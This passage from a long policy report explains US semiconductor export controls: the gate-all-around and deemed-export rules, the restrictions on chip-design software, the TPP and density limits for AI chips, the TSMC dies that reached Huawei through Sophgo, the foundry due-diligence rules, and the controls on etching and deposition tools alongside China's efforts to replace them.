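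Companies with existing partnerships didn't have to wait for their governments, because BIS issued a general licence, a standing permission that needs no application. It covers projects begun by 6 September 2024 with recipients in allied and partner countries, including South Korea and Taiwan. New projects need their own licence or must qualify for the exception. This causes the most difficulty for Taiwan, which isn't a Wassenaar member. Unless BIS has listed Taiwan under the exception, a new project with TSMC gets case-by-case review instead of a presumption of approval.

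### Chinese engineers in American companies

The same rule had to address deemed exports (releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States) because chip companies employ many foreign engineers. BIS treats these releases differently depending on the engineer's nationality and start date and the technology involved.

| Know-how released | Recipient | Treatment under the 2024 rule |
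|---|---|---|
| Controlled etching machines | Any foreign employee | No licence |
| Gate-all-around processes | Citizens of most countries | No licence |
| Gate-all-around processes | Chinese citizens employed by 6 September 2024 | General licence, with reports to BIS |
| Gate-all-around processes | Chinese citizens hired later | Individual licence |

The general licence for existing staff covers future versions of the technology, so an engineer's permission doesn't lapse when the process improves. Companies that use it must report every year, and BIS's *§ 743.7 Reporting on GAAFET General License* (2024) also requires them to report when an employee covered by it leaves. SIA, the US chip industry association, gives the deadline as 30 days. Reporting a departure doesn't stop someone with valuable knowledge from joining a Chinese company, as former ASML engineers have done.

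The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) expected "limited immediate impact" on deemed exports. That is right for the first few years, but the protected group can only shrink. If 10% of the remaining members leave each year, 59% of the original group will be left after five years and 35% after ten.

BIS justified the leniency by saying that American companies struggle to hire and retain foreign experts and already guard their process secrets for commercial reasons. It was more lenient with quantum computing companies, which may also hire new Chinese staff without individual licences as long as they report it. BIS said that requiring licences there would be "devastating" to progress. Chip companies complained of a similar shortage but got relief only for existing employees, probably because their industry is much more mature and a competitor could use its secrets in a factory now.

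The exemption for published papers also covers fundamental research results intended for publication, according to Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. A Chinese student can therefore work on nanosheets at an American university and publish the results. The sequence of steps above is also public. 3E905 protects the details needed to go from making one working transistor to making billions, such as gas mixtures, temperatures and timings.

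### The industry's complaints

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) welcomed the cooperation with allies and the general licence but asked BIS to clear up several points.

The association's most important question was about the term "wafer production facility", which the rule doesn't define even though all of 3E905 depends on it. The association wanted a definition that set a minimum number of wafers produced in a given period. A commercial factory clearly qualifies, but a university cleanroom or a pilot line might not. A numerical threshold would give companies certainty, but a Chinese research institute could also use it to work out how small to keep its line in order to receive American know-how under this entry.

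The rule is also inconsistent about existing staff. BIS's introduction describes them as people who already have access to the technology, while the binding text requires only that they were employed on 6 September 2024. A Chinese engineer who worked on FinFETs that day and moved to gate-all-around chips a year later meets the binding definition but not the introduction's. The association asked which definition applies and whether a company must file a termination report for an employee who becomes an American permanent resident and no longer needs permission.

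The association also asked BIS to let firms headquartered in the United States or partner countries send the technology freely to their own affiliates in partner countries, even for new projects. It argued that this wouldn't increase the risk of diversion to China, since BIS already presumes approval for many of these transfers. That argument is fair for companies with strong internal controls. But each additional site adds people who could take the recipes elsewhere, and the licence requirement at least lets BIS see where the technology goes.

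The association also found that EUV masks for less sensitive chips need a worldwide licence, while EUV masks for some of the most sensitive chips don't, because an older entry covers them.

BIS does not appear to have answered publicly. BIS's current text shows that in April 2026 the general licence still had its original wording on GAAFETs, with no provision for affiliates. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the control list from June 2026, still uses the term "wafer production facility" without defining it. In August 2026, BIS's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* listed no separate topic on the 2024 rule.

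Later rule changes have focused on other areas. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive and mentions no change to the GAAFET controls. The large November 2026 rule covers AI chips and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Whether the controls have had any effect

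So far, 3E905 can't have reduced China's AI computing power much. SMIC still makes FinFETs, and so does TSMC on N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. *Trung Quốc thử sản xuất chip dưới 3 nm*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, notes that Samsung adopted gate-all-around transistors at 3 nm, while TSMC waited until 2 nm. AI accelerators will therefore benefit from these transistors mainly as chip designers move to TSMC's 2 nm and later processes. Even if a Chinese factory had every gate-all-around recipe today, it would still have to solve its problems with yield and wiring.

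The control on design software could matter sooner. No Chinese factory could make a 2 nm chip, but a Chinese company that wants a foreign foundry to make one still needs suitable software to design it.

3E905 may also become more important to China than it now seems, because gate-all-around transistors don't in themselves require EUV lithography. Film growth sets the thickness of the sheets, and a sheet 25 nm wide is easier to pattern than a fin 6 nm wide. Double patterning can turn lines 96 nm apart into gates 48 nm apart, about the spacing in the most advanced processes. EUV is most useful for the dense wiring above the transistors. A factory that can't shrink its wires could still switch from fins to sheets to get more current from each transistor, or the same current from a smaller cell.

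In September 2026 Ye Tianchun, a senior engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics, said that the institute had made working stacked-nanosheet transistors with immersion lithography. The Tom's Hardware article *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV* calls them 3 nm transistors in its headline, but says that the institute hasn't published the gate and metal pitches, sheet size or density needed to check this.

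The institute did publish the ratio of its transistors' on-current to their off-state leakage. The devices reached 970,000 and 760,000, above a threshold of 500,000, which shows that the gate controls the stacked sheets. However, a transistor with a long channel can easily achieve such a ratio because its drain is too far away to interfere. The result would be impressive at a gate length of 15 nm but unremarkable at 100 nm, so without the gate length it is weak evidence of how close China is to a commercial process. Tom's Hardware adds that the institute doesn't yet have a defined process even for research chips.

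The institute has worked on the technology since 2020, before either American control existed. After six years it has working devices, and under 3E905 the United States withholds help with the next stage, making them small, uniform and cheap. But Samsung and TSMC have the most relevant production experience, and American law doesn't automatically cover know-how they developed themselves. Keeping that know-how from China depends largely on South Korean and Taiwanese law and on the companies' own security.

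## Design software and access to foreign chip factories

A company that designs chips but has no factory needs software to lay out a chip and a foundry to make it. The United States restricts Chinese designers' access to both. It can stop software sales within a day, but existing copies keep working. Designers need a foundry's cooperation for every new batch of chips, so restrictions on foundry access stay effective longer.

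### From code to layout

Engineers first write code that describes how data should move through the chip at each tick of its clock. EDA software then turns this code into a layout in four stages.

1. **Logic synthesis.** The program translates the code into a network of standard cells from the foundry's library.
2. **Placement and routing.** The program gives each of many millions of cells a position and connects them with wires in a dozen or more metal layers. Short wires are faster, but cells packed too closely leave no room for wiring.
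3. **Timing analysis.** The program adds up the delays along each path to check that every signal arrives before the next tick.
4. **Design-rule checks.** The program looks for shapes that the foundry can't print reliably. With double patterning, for example, two shapes that lie very close together have to go on different masks. If three shapes are all too close to one another, two masks aren't enough, and an engineer has to move one.

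All four stages use data from the factory. Suppose a chip runs at 2 GHz, which leaves 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) between clock ticks. On one path the transistors take 370 ps and the wires 110 ps, so the signal arrives with 20 ps to spare. If the factory's real wires have 30% more resistance than the design data specifies, they take 143 ps. The signal then arrives 13 ps late, and the chip makes errors at full speed.

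Foundries supply these figures in a process design kit and test the main vendors' programs against each new process. New vendors have trouble entering the market because foundries give early data to vendors whose tools their customers use, and customers want tools that a foundry has already tested. A mistake can waste a set of masks and delay a design by several months, so few designers want to be the first to use a new vendor's tools.

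Three companies had about three-quarters of the world market for chip-design software in 2024: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the mainly US-based software arm of the German company Siemens.

### Six weeks without software

The first US control on design software, 3D006, covered only programs for gate-all-around chips. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added software for multipatterning. Vendors usually rent out their programs for a few years at a time and send the customer a digital key that stops working when the contract ends. Under the same rule, a key needs the same licence as the program it unlocks. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024) describes this as a clarification,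 but in practice it lets BIS block renewals as well as new sales.

The restrictions on deemed exports have little effect on design software. SEMI (2026), a trade association for the chip supply chain, explains that the restrictions apply to technology and source code, whereas vendors normally give users only the finished program. A Chinese engineer in California can therefore usually run tools that a company in Shanghai would need a licence to receive.

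In late May 2025 BIS went much further, sending letters to the three big vendors that required licences for sales of design software to China, including ordinary tools for older kinds of chips. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services. The letters came during a trade dispute in which China was holding back rare earths. BIS withdrew them on 2 July as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports.

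The episode shows how quickly a government can cut off software. Three companies can stop most of the trade by closing accounts, without anyone having to intercept shipments. But a customer whose key was valid until 2027 could keep designing chips throughout. Khan's worry about piracy also applies, since a cracked copy works without a key.

An old copy of the design software becomes less useful as factories change. Designers can keep using it for a 28 nm process almost indefinitely, because that process hardly changes. For a new process, it lacks the latest models and checks, and the vendor's engineers won't help with problems. A long cut-off would therefore have hurt China's most advanced designers first, and most of the damage would have come after the first six weeks.

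The restrictions also hurt the vendors. Synopsys earned about a billion dollars a year in China, and in September 2025, two months after BIS withdrew the letters, it told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new design projects there. BIS gave up the letters in a deal for something unrelated to chip design, which makes it harder to present them purely as a security measure.

### Chinese alternatives

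Huawei has had the longest time to prepare for losing access to foreign design software, because the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, which cut it off from new software and updates. In March 2023 Xu Zhijun, then its rotating chairman, said that Huawei and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. Later that year Huawei released a phone chip made on SMIC's 7 nm-class process. That chip doesn't prove that Huawei's own tools had reached 7 nm, because Huawei could have used old copies of Western programs for some of the work.

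A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 provides some physical evidence of a gap in design resources. TSMC offers designers on its N6 process two libraries of standard cells, a compact one and a faster one with an extra fin in each transistor, which they use on the paths where timing is tightest. Ahmad and Wagner found only compact cells in the Kirin 9030. They attribute this to SMIC's smaller customer base and China's more limited EDA industry. The teardown can't separate the two causes, and a foundry with few customers might not offer a second library even with perfect software.

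BIS put Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, on the Entity List in December 2024. Empyrean is strongest in analogue circuits and display panels. Large digital chips such as AI processors need strong tools for synthesis, placement and timing, where Chinese vendors are further behind. Another Chinese company, Qiyunfang, attracted attention in October 2025 with two new design programs, but they are for drawing circuits and laying out circuit boards, a much easier job than laying out a chip.

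Chinese universities work on individual stages of chip design. Lin Yibo, now at Peking University, led the development of DREAMPlace, a program that uses graphics processors to place cells many times faster than earlier academic software. Its code is public, so export controls don't apply to it. But a prototype for one stage falls far short of a full set of tools that a foundry has tested. The hardest part to copy is probably the decades of corrections vendors have made after customers' chips failed.

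### How the rules measure an AI chip

Even with good software, a Chinese designer who wants a foreign foundry to make an AI chip has to deal with a second set of controls. These depend on how powerful the chip is. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832, the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same and a company can't lower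 it by quoting a different number format.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid by selling several small chips instead of one big one. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the limit of 5.92 for smaller data-centre chips.

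The definition of area matters because adding silicon lowers the density. According to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), only logic dies with non-planar transistors count, so a company can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old factory to the package. On-chip memory counts, which helps designers who use a lot of it. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) excludes high-bandwidth memory and counts every level of stacked logic dies.

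Small enough chips still fall outside the limits. If Nvidia divided the H100 into ten smaller chips, each would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,583, below the 1,600 at which the density limits begin. The buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which is more expensive, uses more power and slows the system down.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if both its performance exceeded the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 and its connections to other chips exceeded 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept their computing performance the same, and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS responded a year later by dropping connection speed from the test, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying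 And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 2,400 was free of the new controls if its density was below 3.2. For a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, the density had to be below 1.6. Nvidia soon had three new chips for China.

| Chip | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
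| A800 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Connection speed (2022) |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Connection speed (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 mm² | 5.3 | TPP of 1,600 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the rule. At its TPP of 2,368, a chip needs a die of at least 740 mm² to stay below a density of 3.2, and the H100's die is big enough. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit falls to 1.6, and the chip would need more than 1,500 mm², nearly twice the largest die a lithography machine can print. So Nvidia took a full-size die and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity.

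TPP also leaves out memory speed. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, but its memory is faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35. When a chatbot writes an answer, fetching data from memory often takes longer than the calculations, so the H20 was much better at that job than its TPP suggests. The US government began to require export licences for it in April 2025.

In January 2026, a BIS rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. It went on sale in 2024, so this time BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to fit existing products. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is well above the limit.

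### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

All these limits work only if someone knows what the chip is and who will get it. In October 2024 TechInsights opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die made by TSMC, four years after TSMC had stopped working for Huawei. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

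CSIS estimates the number of dies at more than two million, based on what government officials told it. If each measured about 665 mm², a wafer would hold about 80 whole dies. At a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, about 41 of them would work, so TSMC would have used nearly 50,000 wafers. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, and its newer dies are about 400 mm². The Taiwanese dies therefore contain about twice as much silicon as a year of Huawei's planned production. Without smuggling any chip-making machines, a single intermediary added more to Huawei's supply of AI chips than SMIC could have in several years at its earlier rate.

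TSMC had the layout file but apparently didn't know who the final customer was. A foundry can't easily work out a chip's TPP either, because that depends on clock speed and on how the designer uses the circuits. It does know how big the die is and how densely its own process packs transistors.

### Counting transistors

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) uses that knowledge. Under this rule, which BIS published in January 2025, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

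- the designer is one that BIS has "approved", or counts as "authorized";
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- a packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of the process, then adding up the dies in the package. At 7 nm, with about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a package reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at 330 mm² of logic. On TSMC's N3P process, with 224 million per square millimetre, it does so at 134 mm². Most phone processors fall below the limit. The die found in Huawei's accelerator would have counted as about 60 billion transistors, so under this rule TSMC could not have treated Sophgo's order as an ordinary chip.

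The packager has to be trustworthy because a foundry may see only one part of the product. A designer could order dies with 25 billion transistors each and have another company package four of them together. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that BIS lists approved designers and packagers, chosen for their low risk of diversion, but does not list approved foundries.

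The transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because ordinary processors are also gaining transistors. A low count only overcomes the presumption that a chip is restricted. The chip is still restricted if the foundry knows that it exceeds the limits on TPP or density.

"Authorized" designers can use foreign chip factories more easily. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, an authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. A further requirement, to have applied for full approval, was due to start in April 2026, but BIS (2026) postponed it to 31 December 2026. Applicants will then keep their authorized status for 180 days.

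### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS published a rule that mainly targets Chinese companies renting computing power abroad but also tightens the foundry rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule removes two ways of overcoming the presumption for designers in a long list of countries, including China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. These designers can generally no longer rely on a low transistor count confirmed by the foundry or packager, and must themselves be approved or authorized.

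This could affect many chips that have nothing to do with AI. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nm, has 19 billion transistors and would have passed the old test easily. Xiaomi can't be an authorized designer because it is Chinese. Unless BIS approves Xiaomi, TSMC would apparently have to treat the company's next phone chip as a data-centre chip. If companies like Xiaomi move to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same scarce advanced production lines, which may slow China's output of AI chips further.

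The rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager transfers a restricted data-centre chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. This will affect some friendly countries sooner than China, which already faced strict limits. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized because Israel is outside the eligible country groups, and expects immediate disruption for any that BIS hasn't already approved.

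Checking the designer as well as the chip is a sensible response to the Sophgo case, since a front company can lie about its customers. A front company in Singapore now needs approval from BIS, but one in Taiwan or Germany could still claim to be authorized by hiding its Chinese owner. Until the end of December, it doesn't have to apply to BIS first.

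## Etching, deposition and inspection tools, and China's replacements for them

A Chinese chip designer that can't use a foreign foundry depends on Chinese factories, which need much more than lithography machines. Making a chip takes over a hundred pieces of equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Most of these machines add material to the wafer, remove it or check the result. Chinese toolmakers have advanced further with these machines than with lithography, so the machines offer the best evidence on whether export controls help China's own suppliers.

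### What the advanced machines do

**Deposition.** In chemical vapour deposition, an older method, gases react on a hot wafer and leave a solid film. In a narrow hole, the film can grow fastest near the top and seal the hole before it fills. Atomic layer deposition avoids this by supplying two gases in turn. The first sticks to the surface until no free spots remain. The machine then flushes out the leftover gas, and the second gas reacts with what has stuck. Each round adds a fraction of a layer of atoms, so a 5 nm film takes 50 rounds at 0.1 nm each. The process is slow, but the film is almost equally thick on top of a structure and deep inside it.

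Epitaxy is a kind of deposition in which the new material continues the crystal pattern of the silicon below. Traces of air or dirt spoil the pattern, so the chamber must be extremely clean.

Newer deposition machines also help with wiring. The tungsten that connects a transistor to the wires above it normally needs a barrier film around it. If the hole is 12 nm wide and the barrier is 3 nm thick, the tungsten is only 6 nm wide and fills a quarter of the hole's area. Its resistance is at least four times what it would be if it filled the hole. BIS describes these contacts and the lowest wires as a bottleneck for transistor performance, and its list includes machines that grow tungsten or molybdenum without a barrier.

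A plasma etcher turns a reactive gas into plasma and pulls its ions straight down into the wafer. One type on the American export-control list, used for DRAM, makes holes less than 40 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. The ions have to travel almost exactly vertically, because in a hole 40 nm wide and 1,200 nm deep, an ion arriving one degree off vertical would drift 21 nm sideways, about half the hole's width.

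The most precise etchers work in cycles, as atomic layer deposition does. A gas chemically changes the top layer of atoms, and low-energy ions then knock off only that layer. The machine has to switch gases quickly and keep the whole wafer at an even temperature.

**Ion implantation and annealing.** An implanter fires a beam of atoms such as boron into the silicon from above. The beam doesn't easily reach the sides of a fin, so some newer machines surround the wafer with plasma instead. The factory then heats the wafer to settle the implanted atoms into the crystal. The heat also makes them spread a distance roughly proportional to the square root of the heating time. If lamps or lasers heat the wafer for a millisecond instead of a second, at the same temperature, the atoms spread about 1/32 as far.

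**Cleaning.** Liquid between tall, narrow structures pulls them together as it dries and can make them collapse. Some cleaning machines therefore dry the wafer with carbon dioxide at a temperature and pressure where it has no surface tension.

**Inspection.** One entry in the American export controls covers machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller. A 300 mm wafer holds about 160 trillion squares of that width. An electron beam checking 100 million of them a second would need more than 18 days per wafer. Factories therefore scan wafers quickly with short-wavelength light and use electron beams only on selected areas. Few companies can make an inspection machine that is both fast and sensitive. A factory without one can still produce chips, but it finds its mistakes later and takes longer to improve its yield.

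### Why multipatterning needs more of them

With a single exposure, a factory deposits one film under the resist and etches twice, once to pattern the film and once to copy the pattern into the layer below. Self-aligned double patterning adds one more deposition and two more etches, and quadruple patterning adds the same again. Quadruple patterning therefore takes three depositions and six etches, not counting the cuts, so a factory that uses it to replace a single EUV exposure needs three times as many of these steps on that layer.

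The steps also have to be more accurate, because the thickness of the spacer film sets the width of a feature on the chip. One of the American entries from December 2024 covers machines that deposit carbon hard masks. BIS says that these films are critical for multipatterning and that denser ones hold their shape better during etching.

The two sets of controls therefore reinforce each other only while China lacks good replacements. If Chinese etching and deposition machines become good enough, factories can use more of them to make up for their older scanners.

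### What is on the lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the first American list in October 2022. It covered only eleven kinds of deposition machine, nearly all for the metal in contacts, wires and gates. The bureau expected the list to add about 50 licence applications a year. Later rules added the other types of machine.

| In force | Government | Main additions apart from lithography |
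|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Eleven kinds of deposition machine |
| July 2023 | Japan | 11 categories for deposition, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for annealing and 1 for inspection |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Some atomic layer deposition and epitaxy machines |
| November 2023 | United States | Precise and selective etching, silicon epitaxy, annealing, cleaning, inspection of EUV masks |
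| December 2024 | United States | Deep etching for DRAM, plasma implantation, new drying methods, defect inspection |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Certain measuring and inspection machines |

Japan's list has 23 categories, including four for lithography. It matters because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials, so some Chinese buyers would have turned to Japan if only the United States had restricted sales. The American rule of December 2024 covered 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

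The entries are very detailed, often giving temperatures, materials and the shape of the hole to fill. A broad entry such as "deposition machines" would cover much of the ordinary trade. The United States dropped its earlier controls on deposition equipment as the technology advanced and foreign companies began to sell it.

However, detailed entries are easier to avoid. Under the 2023 rule, several kinds of deposition machine needed a licence only if they kept the wafer in a high vacuum or inert gas between steps. A toolmaker could have avoided the control by changing the pressure in the part of the machine that moves the wafer. BIS deleted that condition in 2024 so the entries would depend on what the machine can do.

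### Machines that work at any node

Many of these machines work equally well at old and new nodes, so an export officer can't tell from an annealing machine's specifications which chips it will help make.

In December 2024 BIS relaxed the rules on selling some of these tools to ordinary factories in China, as it did for the less accurate immersion scanners. It moved seven kinds of equipment in all, including some etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning machines, from the main list, where sales to any buyer in China need a licence, to lists where the requirement depends mainly on the buyer.

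BIS also added slightly less capable machines to the buyer-based lists. For example, one kind of precise etcher is on the main list if it can switch gases within 300 milliseconds, while an otherwise similar etcher that takes 400 milliseconds is on a buyer-based list.

Another exception allows some sales to factories that belong to restricted companies but don't make advanced chips. As Friedman and colleagues explain, the exporter must notify BIS before shipping, monitor the installed equipment and report every year on how the factory uses it.

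### What the toolmakers sold

In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published the most detailed study so far of who buys these machines. Over 11 months, it collected sales data from the five largest toolmakers (ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron), which have 80–85% of the world market. The data cover the companies' fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee did not independently verify the figures or investigate whether any sale broke the law.

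The five companies earned $38 billion in China in 2024, which was 39% of their revenue and 66% more than in 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the Chinese total, or about $26 billion. The committee concludes that selling to China's chip industry means selling to companies under the Communist Party's direct command. State ownership lets the government tell these companies to buy Chinese machines even when foreign ones are better, though it doesn't prove that their factories make military chips.

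The study also looked at sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List or on either of two other US lists, one for investment and one for links to the Chinese military. The last two lists don't ban sales of machines. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to already-restricted companies, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two companies' combined sales had more than tripled. American law didn't require licences for most of Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to these companies.

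Lam's figures suggest that Washington also restricted some companies only after they had bought a lot of equipment. Companies that were already restricted when they bought provided 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7% in 2024. All companies restricted by February 2025, including those, provided 39% and then 59%. The share from companies restricted only after they bought therefore rose from 10% to 52%. The committee suspects that new companies were stepping in to replace the restricted ones, but some of the new buyers may have been equipping new factories, which buy most of their machines at the start.

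Toolmakers could often get licences to supply even companies on the Entity List. SMIC joined the list in December 2020, but until December 2024 officials presumed denial only for machines "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below. In those four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or were returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved machines were very likely not advanced. In December 2024, BIS began presuming denial for almost everything, with an exception for factories using smaller, 200 mm wafers.

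The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends a ban on selling China any machine that can process 300 mm wafers, which factories use for most chips at about 90 nm and below. The ban would be much easier to enforce, since wafer size is obvious and a toolmaker can't easily design around it. It would also stop China from expanding its production of ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to the Hindustan Times, so the supply of chips for cars and consumer electronics would tighten.

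The committee also says Chinese production of advanced chips would "grind to a halt" without the five companies' machines. That seems too strong for the first few years, because machines already in China would keep running. The claim would be more plausible if the ban also covered repairs and spare parts, and if Japan and the Netherlands enforced it.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. An etcher, for example, needs vacuum pumps, valves, a power supply for the plasma and a wafer holder with precise temperature control. A Chinese company that can design an etcher may still need to import several of these.

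The American control on parts depends on what the buyer will do with them. An American company selling a valve on the control list needs a licence if a Chinese toolmaker will build it into a new etcher. The rule on toolmaking doesn't apply if a Chinese factory will use the valve to repair an etcher it already owns, though the exporter must still check the rules on advanced factories. A factory could therefore order more spares than it needs and pass some to a Chinese toolmaker. That transfer would also need a licence, but it would be hard to detect. BIS introduced the distinction between toolmaking and repair when it revised the control in 2023, and it also stopped applying the control to parts that aren't on the control list.

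American and allied toolmakers also buy parts from suppliers in China, and a strict rule would have cut off those suppliers. BIS gave the toolmakers a temporary licence to keep sending the suppliers less sensitive items, and in 2024 extended most of it to December 2026, as Friedman and colleagues report. BIS wanted to give companies time to find suppliers elsewhere. Meanwhile, the Chinese suppliers can gain experience making parts to foreign standards and later use it to supply Chinese toolmakers.

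### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese factories would have kept buying foreign machines if they could, and that the controls forced them to help Chinese toolmakers catch up. CSIS replies that China had decided to replace foreign machines long before. A Chinese government plan from 2006 called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese companies' share of equipment:

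- 50% of equipment for 90–32 nm chips before 2020;
- 30% of equipment for 20–14 nm chips before 2025.

China was far behind these targets. Chinese companies supplied only about 6% of the chip-making equipment bought in China in 2020. Estimates for 2023 range from 9.6% to 15%, the higher from the research firm Bernstein. According to the Hindustan Times, Bernstein puts the share at under 10% in 2021 and over 25% in 2026.

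The increase is large, but it doesn't show that the controls caused it. The share in Bernstein's figures rose by roughly three percentage points a year from 2021 to 2023 and slightly faster from 2023 to 2026, with no sharp change. The figures also start too late to show a long trend from before the 2022 controls.

The share can also rise without any extra Chinese sales. Suppose Chinese factories buy $15 billion of Chinese equipment and $85 billion of foreign equipment in a year of stockpiling. If foreign purchases then drop to $45 billion while Chinese sales stay the same, the Chinese share rises from 15% to 25%. This effect may explain part of the recent increase, since Chinese buyers stockpiled foreign machines before 2025.

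Chinese companies are strongest in cleaning, etching and some kinds of deposition, and weakest in lithography and inspection. AMEC is best known for its etchers, while Naura sells etching, deposition and cleaning machines. A chipmaker with operations in the United States has bought equipment from ACM Research, which specialises in cleaning, and certified it for its production line. In late 2024, however, CSIS found that factories used Chinese machines almost exclusively for older chips.

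CSIS makes a stronger argument from research spending. It found that the combined research budgets of eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast after 2015, well before most of the controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that the early American actions made China more determined to replace foreign machines, while the later ones also made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get foreign parts and advice. It admits that stockpiling could also explain the slowdown, because factories full of imported machines needed fewer Chinese ones.

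In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers working on it full-time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE a year earlier. The example supports the critics in one respect, since the export control on ZTE seems to have prompted the campaign. It also suggests that lifting the controls now wouldn't restore YMTC's trust in American suppliers.

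Chinese toolmakers have plenty of money. The main state fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, has raised about $100 billion over three rounds, and SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary. The committee argues that such companies may be unable to make good use of more money, so tighter controls couldn't increase their funding much. But toolmakers also need customers who will put up with an unreliable machine and help to improve it. A factory has little reason to do that if it can buy from Lam, and export controls prevent it from doing so.

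The committee accepts that narrow controls can help Chinese toolmakers in this way, and argues for much broader ones. Suppose China can make seven of the ten kinds of machine that a new production line needs. If foreign companies can sell the other three, the factory opens and the seven Chinese suppliers get orders and experience. If the factory can't get those three machines anywhere, it has no use for the other seven. This argument is strong for new advanced lines but weaker for older chips, where China is closer to having a complete set of machines and a ban would give Chinese suppliers a protected market.

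### The toolmakers' case

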